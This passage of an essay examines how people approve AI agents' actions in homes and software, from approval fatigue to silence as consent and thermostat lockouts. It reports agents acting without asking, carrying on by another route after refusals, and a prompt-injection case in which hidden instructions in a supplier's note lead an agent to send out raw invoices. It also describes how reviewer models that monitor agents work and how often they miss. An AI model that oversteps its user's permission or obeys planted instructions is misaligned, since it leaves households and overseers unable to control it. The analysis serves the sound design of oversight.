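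Participants gave the application an average of 83.8 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, and 6.1 out of 7 for being easy rather than complicated. GPT-4 was instructed to write so that the user would see it as "my best friend", which may have raised the scores. At home, that friendly tone could make people less inclined to question a proposal. Nobody in the study had to live with a routine or pay for one, so the scores don't show how often people would accept the agent's suggestions or how soon they would stop reading them.

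The design shows how easily a language-model agent can act without asking permission. When someone describes a routine, the model turns the description into structured data, the software creates the routine, and a chat message tells the user. The user can override the routine by editing or deleting it, but only after the software has saved it.

The instructions also tell the model to put the action in a routine called "DAILY" when the user doesn't name one, and to create that routine if it doesn't exist. A person who types "start the dishwasher at two" might mean tonight only, but could end up with a standing instruction, much as the man with the visiting daughter did. In this case, the agent could have found out by asking "Just tonight, or every night?"

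## Approval given without checking

Even when an agent asks the right question, a person may approve its proposal without reading it, without understanding it, or without being able to tell from it what will happen. The software records the same approval in each case, so the record is weak evidence that the person knew what they were agreeing to.

Suppose an agent sends its plan for the night at ten every evening, and for three weeks the plan is to charge the battery. On the twenty-second evening the plan is to sell the battery's stored energy instead, and someone taps "yes" without reading the prompt. The prompt was clear, and they would have refused if they had read it.

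Even a careful reader cannot judge the effect of "set reserve_soc=5" from the approval prompt alone. The agent is asking permission to let the battery run down to 5% of its capacity ("soc" stands for state of charge). On a 10 kWh battery, that leaves 0.5 kWh, enough to supply a house drawing 1 kW for about 30 minutes in a power cut. An electrician would understand the abbreviation, but would still need the battery's size and the house's consumption to work out how long the power would last.

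An approval prompt can be short, readable and true but still omit an earlier step that matters. Suppose an agent lowers a home battery's reserve from 40% to 5% in the afternoon so that the car can use some of the charge. It later asks the user, "Sell 3 kWh for £1.20? The battery will stay above its reserve." The prompt doesn't mention that the reserve was lowered, so the user can't tell from it that staying above the reserve no longer protects the household.

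Sending fewer prompts might help someone who gets them while brushing their teeth, but it wouldn't help someone who doesn't understand `reserve_soc` or someone who can't see what happened in the afternoon.

### What programmers approve

Most of the evidence comes from agents that write software and ask permission to run commands or change files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accept 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most commands are routine, and a careful reader would also accept nearly all of them, so neither figure proves carelessness. A better test is how users respond when the agent proposes a bad command.

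Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. An automatic check, in which a model reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

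The share of testers who refused the dangerous command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline fits approval fatigue, the loss of attention as prompts pile up. But about five in six testers approved the command even early on, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. If the household in the earlier battery example caught bad proposals at the testers' overall rate, asking for approval would be worth about 28p a night, compared with 62p for acting silently.

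Anthropic published these figures to justify making its automatic check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone protecting their own files. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constantly asking people for confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the check still misses 11% of the dangerous commands.

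People also use approval prompts less as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users do so about twice as often but also interrupt the agent more, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. They may be watching the agent work instead of approving each step. That is a reasonable way to supervise a program running in front of them, but a household can't supervise a battery that way while everyone is asleep.

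Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half of the 107 said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike. "After that, I stopped caring," the interviewee said. These figures are self-reported, so people probably check requests less carefully than the figures suggest.

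Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because the approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline. Even if a user has approved forty requests from an energy agent, the agent therefore has weak grounds for assuming they would approve the next one.

Unchecked approvals also appear in reports of real damage. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of programming agents misusing files, from wiped drives to leaked passwords. Some reports described a weakness that had not yet harmed anyone. Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both). Faults in the software around the model were more common, contributing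 to 218 reports. These counts don't show how often approval fails, because people are more likely to post about failures than about uneventful use.

One of the uninformative prompts was a request to run `python3 setup.py`. Approving it authorises whatever the script contains, even though the command looks routine. The household equivalent would be "Run scene: Winter Eco", where the scene is a dozen settings that somebody saved last year.

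### Fewer prompts, or one plan

One remedy is to stop asking about actions that can do little harm. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox, a set of folders and internet addresses where Claude Code works freely, asking only when it needs to go outside them. Anthropic reports that this cut prompts by 84%. A standing permission to keep the living room between 18 and 21 °C works similarly.

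Anthropic argues that the boundary for its office agent, Claude Cowork, should be absolute, because people who can't read commands shouldn't have to judge exceptions. The same reasoning supports blocking a few household actions outright, such as skipping the hot-water disinfection cycle.

A boundary doesn't protect what is inside it, so an agent confined to a project folder can still delete the project. People also set boundaries too wide. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run some commands without asking, and Anthropic found that many of these rules in effect allowed any command. Someone at home could likewise press "always allow" on a routine prompt about charging and so permit the agent to sell energy from the battery too.

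People who see fewer prompts don't necessarily give each one more attention. In Yan's experiment, people who had set rules beforehand saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but they approved an overreaching action more readily when asked than people who decided on every action. Both groups read the same plain-language descriptions, so jargon doesn't explain the difference.

The comparison is rough, because the rules group saw prompts only in categories they had marked "ask", and 18 actions are probably too few to tire anyone. Some people may also have wanted what they approved, since a person can welcome $12 of travel insurance they never requested. That explanation is less convincing for the 17 of 23 people in the rules group who, when asked, let the agent read private messages.

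People seem to engage more when an agent shows them a whole plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take single actions, according to Anthropic. A plan contains choices that people care about, and they can compare it with what they asked for. But people may reject a plan only because they want a different one, and Anthropic reports no test with deliberately bad plans, so the 39% doesn't show that people catch mistakes.

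The agent could send the household its plan in one evening message that gives the time the car will finish charging, the lowest overnight temperature, the battery's reserve and the total cost. If prices or the weather change at midnight, the household's approval no longer covers the revised plan. The agent should then do only what its standing permission allows, since nobody is awake to approve the changes.

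Software can also hold back an agent's finished work until a person reviews it. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes in a temporary area, where the agent can inspect and undo them, until the user accepts or discards them all. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. A home energy system can hold back a schedule too, but once the schedule runs, the system can't take back electricity it has sold or undo a night in a cold house.

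### Asking only when an action looks risky

With risk-based prompting, software screens each action and prompts a person only about the doubtful ones. In April 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian) reported that 15 of 21 agent products prompted for individual actions and none screened by risk. In August, Anthropic made its version of risk-based prompting, auto mode, the default on Claude Code's main subscription plans.

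Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review. A second model reviews most other actions. It first makes a quick, strict decision, then reasons at more length about any action it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to approve an action. A model that reviews an energy agent's actions should likewise not receive the agent's explanations, such as a claim that the household would want the action.

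In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but read too much into something the user said. For example, it could take "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. A household reviewer could similarly take a user's approval to sell power on Monday as permission for the agent to sell again on Tuesday.

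When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the job. It turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Looking for another way helps when the objection was to a particular command, but not when it was to the whole idea. A family that refuses to have the heating turned down doesn't want the agent to shorten the heating hours instead. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, then watched the agent carry on by a different route, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the refusals.

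*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that compared asking for approval based on risk with always asking and never asking. The agents in it sent messages and did not control physical devices. Each of 450 people gave an agent personal information, some of which they wanted to keep from the others in a group chat. The agent then wrote to simulated colleagues or relatives on their behalf. With no autonomy, it needed approval for every message. With full autonomy, it sent every message while the person watched. With risk-contingent autonomy, it held back only messages that a detector had flagged as sensitive.

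People with the risk-contingent agent felt more in control than those who approved every message, although they had less control in practice. They were also the most likely to recognise that the agent had revealed something sensitive, at 68%, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those whose agent had full autonomy. These percentages seem to come from the participants whose agents had access to everything, about 50 in each group, so the gap between 68% and 62% is about three people. They include everyone who recognised a leak, whether or not they stopped it.

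The result is encouraging about how people experience risk-based prompting, but it is weak evidence that the prompting makes them better at checking. It also depends on the detector, which missed 61 disclosures in 2,250 messages and raised three false alarms. A household detector might do worse, because it would have to recognise situations such as an unusual cold spell or a guest in the back bedroom.

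### Eight hours without heating

A detector that checks one action at a time can miss a forbidden sequence of actions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. Nothing in that request looks wrong, because the user has approved the recipient and permitted the tool, and the file name is unremarkable.

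A house can get cold in the same way without an attacker. Suppose the household has told the agent "don't let it drop below 18 °C", and has separately allowed it to pause the heating for up to three hours, choose when to heat the water, and charge the car. It is 21 °C inside and 5 °C outside, and the house loses heat like the well-insulated one that Michelon and colleagues modelled.

| Time | Action | Temperature afterwards if this were the only action |
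|---|---|---|
| 17:00–20:00 | Pause the heating while electricity is expensive | About 19 °C |
| 20:00–22:00 | Heat the water tank, which occupies the heat pump | About 19.5 °C |
| 22:00–01:00 | Charge the car, leaving too little supply for the heat pump | About 19 °C |

Together they leave the house unheated for eight hours, and by 01:00 it is just under 16 °C. The prompt at ten o'clock might read only "Charge the car until 01:00 for £2.22?", which anyone would approve.

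Hossain and colleagues propose building the prompt around the consequence. The prompt quotes the user's original instruction and shows the exact action. The description of the action comes from a record of events rather than the agent's account. The prompt then states the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps, links to the evidence, and marks any gaps. For the car, it could read: "You asked for at least 18 °C. The heating has been off since 17:00. Charging now would keep it off until 01:00, when the house would be just under 16 °C."

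They tested the idea on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces. Each person judged 12 requests about email, documents and purchasing, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
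| Those details, the user's instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Rearranging those facts reduced unsafe approvals from 32.5% to 24.2%, or ten fewer out of 120. The adjusted estimate is a drop of 7.9 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. The new prompt made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either the log or the new prompt. The cold house takes three steps to explain, so the new prompt may not help there either.

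Software may be able to catch the cold-house problem without a person's help. Hossain and colleagues also let their monitoring software block requests by itself. In 120 simulated attacks on one agent, unsafe actions carried out fell from 52 to 6, while legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. A validator in the home could project the temperature for the whole night and refuse the car's ten o'clock start because the house would fall below 18 °C.

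### What carries over to a home

A programmer may see dozens of prompts in an afternoon, while a household might see one an evening. The fall from 17% to 5% happened within single sessions, so it may not apply to households. But fifty evenings is less than two months, and attention could fade over that time too. The 17% is more worrying because it comes from people who had seen few prompts. Households may also approve too little. Tariff Agent's users accepted only 38% of its texts, partly because a household can ignore a message, whereas a programmer often has to answer before work continues.

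Householders usually know less about kilowatts than programmers know about commands, so they are less likely to spot a bad technical setting. But they can answer a question like "Is anyone sleeping in the back bedroom tonight?", and the agent can do the arithmetic itself.

Bad proposals are probably also rarer in a home than in these experiments. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, and people who see a bad proposal only once a month probably check less carefully.

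The biggest difference may be in what people learn from their mistakes. Programmers often notice a deleted file within minutes and can sometimes restore it. Someone who lets the agent sell the battery's reserve gets a little money that night, and usually nothing bad happens, because power cuts are rare. After a year of this, saying yes seems perfectly safe, and the user learns otherwise only when the power fails and the reserve is gone. The prompt therefore has to describe that outcome in advance.

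### Rewriting "set reserve_soc=5"

Suppose the household has set a 40% reserve on its 10 kWh battery, and the selling price will reach 40p this evening. A poor prompt would say "Agent requests: set reserve_soc=5", with buttons for "Allow", "Deny" and "Always allow". At 16:30 the agent could send this instead:

Suppose a household has told its agent to keep 40% of the battery for power cuts, and the agent asks whether it may sell most of that reserve tonight. The agent explains that selling down to 5% would make about £1. It also tells the household that if the power fails before 02:00, the battery could last as little as 30 minutes with the heating on, instead of 4 hours, or 2½ hours instead of 20 with only the fridge, router and a few lights. The household can keep the 40%, allow the sale for tonight only, or tell the agent never to suggest this. If nobody answers by 17:45, the battery keeps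 its 40%.

Selling 3.5 kWh brings in £1.40, and replacing it overnight at 10p per kWh costs about 39p after losses, which leaves roughly £1. The times are based on the house drawing 1 kW with the heating on and 200 watts with it off. Ordinary code should calculate these figures, since language models have been poor at estimating costs, and tapping any number should show its source. If the agent had already lowered the reserve for the car that afternoon, the message would have to include that.

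"Sell, tonight only" authorises one command, which lowers the reserve at 18:00 and restores it by 02:00. If the price drops or a storm warning arrives before the sale, the approval lapses. There is no "always allow" button, because people give a notification less thought than a standing permission to sell the reserve deserves. "Never suggest this" lets the household rule out selling the reserve altogether, so the agent can't ask for 10% an hour later.

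If nobody answers, the household loses about £1 and keeps its emergency power. The agent doesn't ask again that evening. It records this as no answer rather than a refusal, and treats neither as evidence that the household wants a lower reserve.

Nobody has tried this wording on real households. A developer could test it as Anthropic tested its own prompts, by occasionally showing volunteers a proposal they should refuse and counting how many refuse it. This wording also makes the offer look like a bad deal, and a developer who read it might decide not to send it.

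## Acting on silence: notice, opt-out and override

An agent that treats every unanswered message as a refusal gives up a saving whenever its owner is in the bath. Many energy programmes do the opposite and go ahead unless the household objects. Three different claims can support that:

1. The household got a message about the action and didn't answer, so it gave permission.
2. A company put the household into an arrangement that it could have left, and it stayed, so it gave permission.
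3. The household could have stopped the action while it was happening and didn't, so it approved.

Tariff Agent's "switch and notify" setting needed none of these claims, because its users had chosen the setting themselves. The claims matter when users have not made such a choice, or made it years ago and expected something milder.

### What silence needs before it can count

Silence is sometimes consent. In *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation* (1976), the philosopher A. John Simmons gives the example of a chairman who moves a board meeting to another day, asks whether anyone objects, and hears nothing. Simmons argues that silence counts as consent only if people know that it will count, have a definite and reasonable time in which to object, can object easily, and would not suffer badly for objecting.

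For a household agent, this means that the person has received a message explaining what will happen if they don't answer, and has time to reply and a free, simple way to refuse. The chairman also has the advantage of seeing that everyone in the room is awake. David Hume made a related point in 1748 against the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He wrote that one might as well claim that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea.

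The three claims fail in different ways when a resident is asleep, away or ill:

| Resident | Silence after a message | Staying in a default | Not overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asleep | Means nothing if the message came after bedtime | Tonight's sleep doesn't matter if they had weeks to leave | Means nothing unless the heat or cold wakes them |
| Away | They may read the message without knowing that a guest has stayed on | Counts only if they expected it to cover an empty house | Nobody is there to feel the change |
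| Ill | They may see the message but be unable to deal with it | They may have accepted it when they were well | They may be unable to reach the control, or not notice the heat |

Silence can also be weak evidence of what people want, which is a separate problem from whether it gives permission. Suppose a share $o$ of households would object to an action, and an objection gets through with probability $h$, which covers seeing the message, reading it and finding the button. If nobody objects by mistake, the share of silent households that object is

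$$\frac{o(1-h)}{1-oh}.$$

If $o$ is 20% and an objection has a 90% chance of getting through ($h$), only 2.4% of the silent households object. If $h$ falls to 50%, 11% of them do. If everyone is asleep, $h$ is zero and the share is still 20%, so the agent has learned nothing by sending the message.

A household can decide in advance what its silence will mean, for example "Tell me by eight, and if I haven't answered by nine, run the dishwasher when you like." The permission then comes from that instruction, and the message gives the household a chance to veto the plan. This arrangement seems fine for running a dishwasher, but not for selling the battery's reserve. The agent should also treat a message it knows was not delivered as if it had never been sent.

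### Moving Sacramento onto new prices

A large trial of electricity prices provides evidence against the second claim, although that claim looks stronger than the first because a household may have months to leave. The trial did not involve remote control of devices. *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2020) analyses the trial, which Sacramento's public utility ran from 2011 to 2013. The utility invited some randomly chosen households to join a new tariff and told others that it would move them to it unless they declined.

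One new tariff charged 27 cents per kWh between 4 and 7 p.m. on summer weekdays. The other charged 75 cents in those hours, but only on 12 days each summer, with at least a day's warning. The standard price was between 9 and 18 cents, depending on a household's monthly use.

About 20% of the invited households joined, after two mailings, a door hanger and weeks of phone calls. The households that the utility switched to the new tariff by default got one mailing and a reminder postcard, and fewer than 5% declined. At the end of the second summer, about 90% of those who hadn't moved house were still on it.

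Because the utility assigned households at random, the groups should have contained similar shares of people who wanted the tariff. So only about a fifth of the 96% who stayed on the 75-cent tariff by default would have joined if the utility had invited them. Most households would have ended up on either tariff depending on which letter they got. Their inaction is therefore poor evidence of permission, and equally poor evidence of reluctance, since most of the people who ignored the invitation hadn't refused anything either.

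Households could leave with a phone call, a text or an email, so the effort involved is unlikely to explain why they stayed. If people had been weighing that effort against the money, the households with the most to lose should have been the most likely to leave, but Fowlie and colleagues found almost no relationship between potential losses and opting out. Of those who opted out of the 75-cent tariff, 48% would have saved money on it without changing their habits. The researchers conclude that inattention explains the pattern better than the effort of switching. The inattention may even have been sensible, because the new prices would have changed the monthly bill by less than $10 for more than 90% of households.

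This weakens the case for treating silence as consent whenever a list of conditions is met. The utility had sent notice, allowed plenty of time and made objecting easy and free, yet most people who stayed silent still seem not to have considered the question. A reminder before the second summer prompted more of the defaulted households to leave, which also suggests that some had stayed without thinking about it.

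The benefits of this default are decent reasons for a utility to choose it, but they don't show that customers gave permission. Households that stayed only because of the default cut their use by about 0.24 kWh per hour during the 75-cent periods, compared with 0.66 kWh for those who had actively joined. Many of the defaulted households had evidently noticed the tariff, and could still leave once they had. Participants' bills also fell, by about $4.50 on an average summer bill of $114 in the defaulted group.

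The case for a default is weaker when a company controls devices. A household that ignores a price pays a few dollars more but still decides when to run its air conditioner, while one that ignores a remote-control programme may get a hot bedroom. The Sacramento trial also excluded households in medical assistance programmes, who could be hurt most by a wrong default. If a company shipped an energy agent with battery exports switched on, most customers would probably leave them on, and the company would learn very little about whether they wanted to sell power.

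### Who overrides a thermostat

The third claim is most plausible for thermostats, because people can feel what the device is doing. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* reports an Ontario trial in which people turned down the temperature by hand on about 5% of summer days. The rate was above 6% on days hotter than 80 °F (27 °C) and 2.8% on days that stayed below 70 °F (21 °C).

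This figure covers every household in the sample, including those without the automatic feature, which were overriding their own schedules. It therefore doesn't measure how often people rejected automation. It also counts only changes made between 11:00 and 17:00, and leaves out days on which someone had already fixed the temperature by 10:00.

Other results from the trial are more useful for judging what it means when people leave the thermostat alone. Of the 2,133 households, 1,649 overrode their thermostat at least once, so most knew how. Overriding also worked. The feature raised the target temperature by about 1.7 °F (0.9 °C) in ordinary afternoon hours, and that increase disappeared in the hours after an override. People tended to override just after the gap between the actual and preferred temperatures widened sharply. So when someone is at home, awake and able to reach the thermostat,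 leaving it alone is some evidence that they don't much mind the temperature.

But often nobody was at home. The researchers sorted the households into three equal groups by how much movement the thermostat's sensors detected in the afternoon. The feature reduced air conditioning in all three groups, but increased discomfort only in the group that was usually at home, by an average of 0.4 to 1.0 °F in the afternoon. In the other two groups, a day without an override could mean that the house was empty. Saving energy in an empty house is a good result, since nobody is made uncomfortable, but the lack of an override there doesn't show that the household approved.

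Households could choose how aggressively the feature worked on a scale from 1 to 5, with 4 as the starting value. Over about six months, 72% kept their first choice and 7% turned the feature off by moving to 1. Of those who made any change, 45% chose a stronger setting, so they weren't all trying to avoid the feature. As with the Sacramento default, it is unknown how many of the 72% were content and how many had forgotten about the scale.

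The price feature handled one kind of silence well by staying off until the household had named its electricity company and confirmed that it paid time-of-use prices. About 80% of the 1,319 households that received encouragement enrolled in the wider software package, but only 367 activated the price feature. Many probably didn't know the answers or skipped the questions. Requiring answers lost a lot of potential savings, roughly C$0.22 to C$0.29 per household per day, but it prevented the feature from letting a house get warmer when someone had closed the setup screen too early.

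### Batteries and cars give less warning

People notice when a room gets warm, but they can't feel a home battery draining. According to Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022), the American utility's Colorado battery pilot had 150 customers and had carried out 64 charging and discharging events by the end of September 2022. The company didn't report how often customers had overridden these events. Even a rate near zero would be weak evidence of approval, because most people would notice a drained battery only in a power cut.

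Car charging falls somewhere in between, because the owner does find out, but usually when unplugging the car in the morning, too late for an override to help. An override rate from a managed-charging trial would therefore be hard to interpret unless the trial also reported how often cars left with less charge than their owners needed. A low override rate would be good evidence that the arrangement suited owners if their cars nearly always had enough charge, but if cars were often short of charge, it would suggest that owners hadn't known in time.

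Sending a message such as "The car will be at 70% by seven" at nine in the evening would at least give the owner time to object.

### Colorado, 30 August 2022

All of these programmes let people object while the control was in effect, but Xcel took that ability away for an afternoon in Colorado. Its AC Rewards programme paid customers $100 to enrol and $25 a year to let the company adjust their thermostats when demand was high. On a Tuesday when temperatures passed 90 °F (32 °C), customers who tried to turn up their air conditioning saw a message about an "energy emergency" and couldn't change the setting.

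Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that Xcel locked 22,000 customers out of their thermostats for hours. Tony Talarico found the thermostat in his partner's home fixed at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C), and some people on social media reported indoor temperatures as high as 88 °F (31 °C). Latin Post's *Colorado Residents Got Thermostats Locked at 78 Degrees* (2022) puts the programme's entire Colorado membership at 22,190, so the 22,000 figure seems to include everyone whose thermostat was subject to the lock. Probably fewer people tried to change the temperature and failed.

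Emmett Romine, a vice-president at Xcel, defended this by saying that the programme was voluntary and that members had agreed to give up some control to save money and make the system more reliable. He blamed the emergency on an unexpected outage in Pueblo combined with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning. According to 9NEWS, a unit at a power plant had gone offline, and Xcel said it wasn't selling energy out of state. Latin Post reports that the company let customers opt out of events at any time, except in system emergencies.

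Customers had signed up for the programme, which had an exception for emergencies, so Xcel wasn't formally relying on their silence. But their enrolment is weaker evidence that they understood they could be locked out. This was the first lockout in the programme's six years, and members had learned from experience that they could refuse adjustments. Talarico said that they could normally override such messages and that he had no idea the company could lock him out. Someone can knowingly agree to adjustments that they can cancel without agreeing to one that they can't, especially if the difference is in a clause that has never been applied before.

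An emergency gives a utility some justification for locking thermostats. If it runs short of power, it may have to cut off whole neighbourhoods, and for most people a few hours at 78 °F is much better than a blackout. But this justification depends on the harm avoided, so it would apply equally to people who had never joined the programme. It also doesn't explain why someone with a medical problem should be unable to override the lock. A utility could lock most thermostats and still allow an override for anyone who needs one, though some people would use it dishonestly.

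Notice was a problem in an older Xcel programme too. Denver7 later spoke to a woman in Greeley whose home reached 80 °F (27 °C) that Tuesday. She thought her air conditioner had broken and paid $99 for a service call. She wasn't in AC Rewards, but had joined another scheme, Saver's Switch, a decade earlier, and said it had cycled her air conditioner without warning. Others said they had never signed up for AC Rewards but had lost control of their air conditioning anyway. Those accounts are unconfirmed, and a previous occupant or another member of the household could have enrolled without their knowledge.

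Xcel Energy had some warning that customers needed better information. In an April 2022 notice, it described an evaluation which found that more education could improve the experience of AC Rewards customers. According to the same notice, a simpler online sign-up and renewed marketing tripled enrolment between May and August 2020, to more than 12,000 devices. Simplifying sign-up is reasonable, but it also makes it easier to join without reading about emergencies.

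It is harder to establish what changed after the lockout. Xcel Energy's November 2022 update counts more than 6,300 new AC Rewards participants that year and doesn't mention the lockout. Its figures stop at the end of September and leave out departures, so they can't show whether the lockout led people to leave. The *Comprehensive Settlement Agreement* (2022), filed with the Colorado Public Utilities Commission that December, covers Xcel's programmes for 2023, but its section on demand response contains no term about overriding thermostats.

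The programme's current sign-up page, hosted by Greater Grid, says customers can "opt out of any event, any time". Xcel may have given up emergency lockouts, or the page may summarise terms that still allow them. A Google page for Xcel customers with Nest thermostats says they can stop taking part by changing the temperature. It also says that "critical" events may happen at any hour, but not whether customers can opt out of those in the same way.

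Other organisations state more clearly whether customers can opt out. In its *TempWise Pilot Program FAQ*, the utility Seattle City Light promises never to override a customer's decision to opt out. In *How can I opt out of an Active Savings Event?*, the thermostat maker Emerson lists "mandatory events" that users can't leave.

A household agent could make ordinary events more acceptable. It could stay in an event while every room was within the household's limits and opt out when a room was about to go outside them, whether or not anyone was awake. Staying in would then depend on limits the household had set, rather than on whether anyone was paying attention that afternoon. But the agent can't keep a baby's room below a promised temperature if somebody else can lock the thermostat. It should tell the household about this exception and get an explicit yes before enrolling the home in exchange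 for $100.

### What the law asks for

In Colorado, the programme's terms determined what Xcel could do. Elsewhere, legislation partly determines what is allowed. Most of these rules apply to companies that sell control services or devices. The details of the rules change often, so their dates matter.

The European Union's 2019 electricity directive covers aggregators, companies that combine the flexible demand of many customers and sell it in electricity markets. Customers may sign an aggregation contract without their supplier's consent, and the aggregator must fully inform them of its terms. The article on these contracts doesn't require approval for each control event or guarantee an override, so one signature could cover years of events. A household running an agent for its own home is not an aggregator, because it doesn't sell the combined demand of several customers. If the agent signs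 the home up with an aggregator, the aggregator's duties apply to that contract.

The same directive requires suppliers to get a customer's consent before moving them to a tariff that follows wholesale prices. That would rule out enrolling customers in such a tariff by default, as Sacramento did with its own tariffs. The rule would not cover Sacramento's tariffs, because their prices were fixed in advance.

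Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, people don't have to pay for services they never ordered, and their failure to respond doesn't count as consent. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company that relies on consent to use personal data, such as readings that show when a house is empty, can't treat silence, inactivity or pre-ticked boxes as consent. The regulation exempts purely household activity, so a family can let its own agent read its thermostat, but the exemption doesn't cover a company that processes those readings for the family.

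Britain's Energy Act 2023 gave ministers powers to set standards for smart appliances and to license load controllers, which are organisations that remotely adjust customers' electricity use. A licensed company's duties on consent depend on the detailed licence conditions. The government aimed the scheme at companies that control devices for customers, so it does not obviously cover a household scheduling its own dishwasher. It might cover the maker of a cloud-based agent, since the maker's servers would send the commands.

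Earlier British regulations, from 2021, set a default but give the owner a choice. They require new private car chargers to come with charging hours set outside the weekday peaks of 08:00–11:00 and 16:00–22:00. On first use, when the owner is paying attention to the charger, it must let them accept, change or remove those hours. It must also let them override the hours later. The seller is responsible for meeting these requirements, and a household's agent can change the hours with the owner's permission.

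A 2019 California law lets the state's energy commission set standards for appliances that can shift their electricity use. It defines this shifting, called flexible demand, as done by the customer directly or by a third party with the customer's consent. The commission's first standard under the law covers controls for swimming-pool equipment, which must come with a daytime schedule that the owner can change. The standard binds manufacturers and sellers, so it wouldn't stop a household's own agent from changing the settings of a pool pump that nobody had mentioned.

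The state also had a dispute like Colorado's, but before anyone had lost control of a thermostat. In January 2008, the commission was considering a building standard that would have required new thermostats to accept emergency settings that occupants couldn't override. It dropped that requirement after a public outcry.

Germany's rule would most clearly apply to a household's own agent. Under section 14a of the Energy Industry Act, as the network regulator applied it from January 2024, when the local grid is at risk of overload, its operator can temporarily limit new heat pumps, car chargers, air conditioners and batteries that draw more than 4.2 kW. The operator must leave each device at least 4.2 kW, with a higher minimum for large heat pumps, and owners get lower network charges in return. Owners of new devices can't opt out. The operator's authority comes from legislation, so it doesn't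 need to treat anyone's silence as consent.

A household agent has to plan around that limit. Suppose a 7.4 kW charger starts at 00:15 and would normally finish at 06:15. If the operator holds it to 4.2 kW for two hours, the car falls 6.4 kWh behind and needs another 52 minutes, so it finishes at 07:07 and misses a 07:00 deadline. Starting at midnight would have met the deadline.

The German rules also leave the household a choice. Instead of accepting a separate limit on each device, it can have the operator send one combined limit to its energy management system, which divides the power among them. For a car charger and an ordinary heat pump, the guaranteed minimum is

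$$4.2 + 0.8 \times 4.2 = 7.56\ \text{kW}.$$

The agent could pause the heat pump and charge the car at full speed. In the well-insulated house that Michelon and colleagues modelled, two hours without heating would lower the indoor temperature by about 1.5 °C when it is 5 °C outside. The household should still decide whether the power goes to the car or to heating the bedroom, and it can do so before the operator's signal arrives in the middle of the night.

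## Who can give permission in a shared home

Someone who lives alone can decide for themselves whether to charge the car or heat a bedroom. In a family, one adult may hold the account with the energy agent, another may pay the bill, a teenager may tell the agent to charge the car, and a grandmother may sleep in the bedroom that gets cold. The software can usually identify only the account that sent the command. If it treats that account's approval as the whole household's, the other three people may have had no say.

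The account that controls a home's devices often belongs to whoever likes technology. *We Just Use What They Give Us* calls people who introduce new functions to a connected home "pilot users" and everyone else "passenger users". Its interviews suggest that the home comes to reflect the pilots' values, which makes the devices harder for passengers to use. *A Survey of User Perspectives on Security and Privacy* (2022) describes an 18-person study which found that the people who led the set-up had access to more functions, and that the technology reproduced existing differences in power, such as those between parents and children. One participant in *Control in Context* (2026) said that his wife can't change the routines he adds in a certain app. Having set up the thermostat is a poor reason for one person to decide the temperature for everyone else.

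### Whose yes and whose no

The answers in this table are judgements about who should decide, and the law may differ.

| Situation | Whose yes suffices | Whose no should stop the action | What the agent can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes letting a back bedroom cool to 17 °C | The person who sleeps there | The same person, whoever pays the bill | The temperature, if that room has a sensor, but not who is in the bed |
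| A landlord owns the heat pump in a tenant's flat | The tenant for temperatures and hours; the landlord for technical settings | The tenant for anything that changes the temperature; the landlord for anything that could damage the pump | Who has administrator rights, but not what the lease says |
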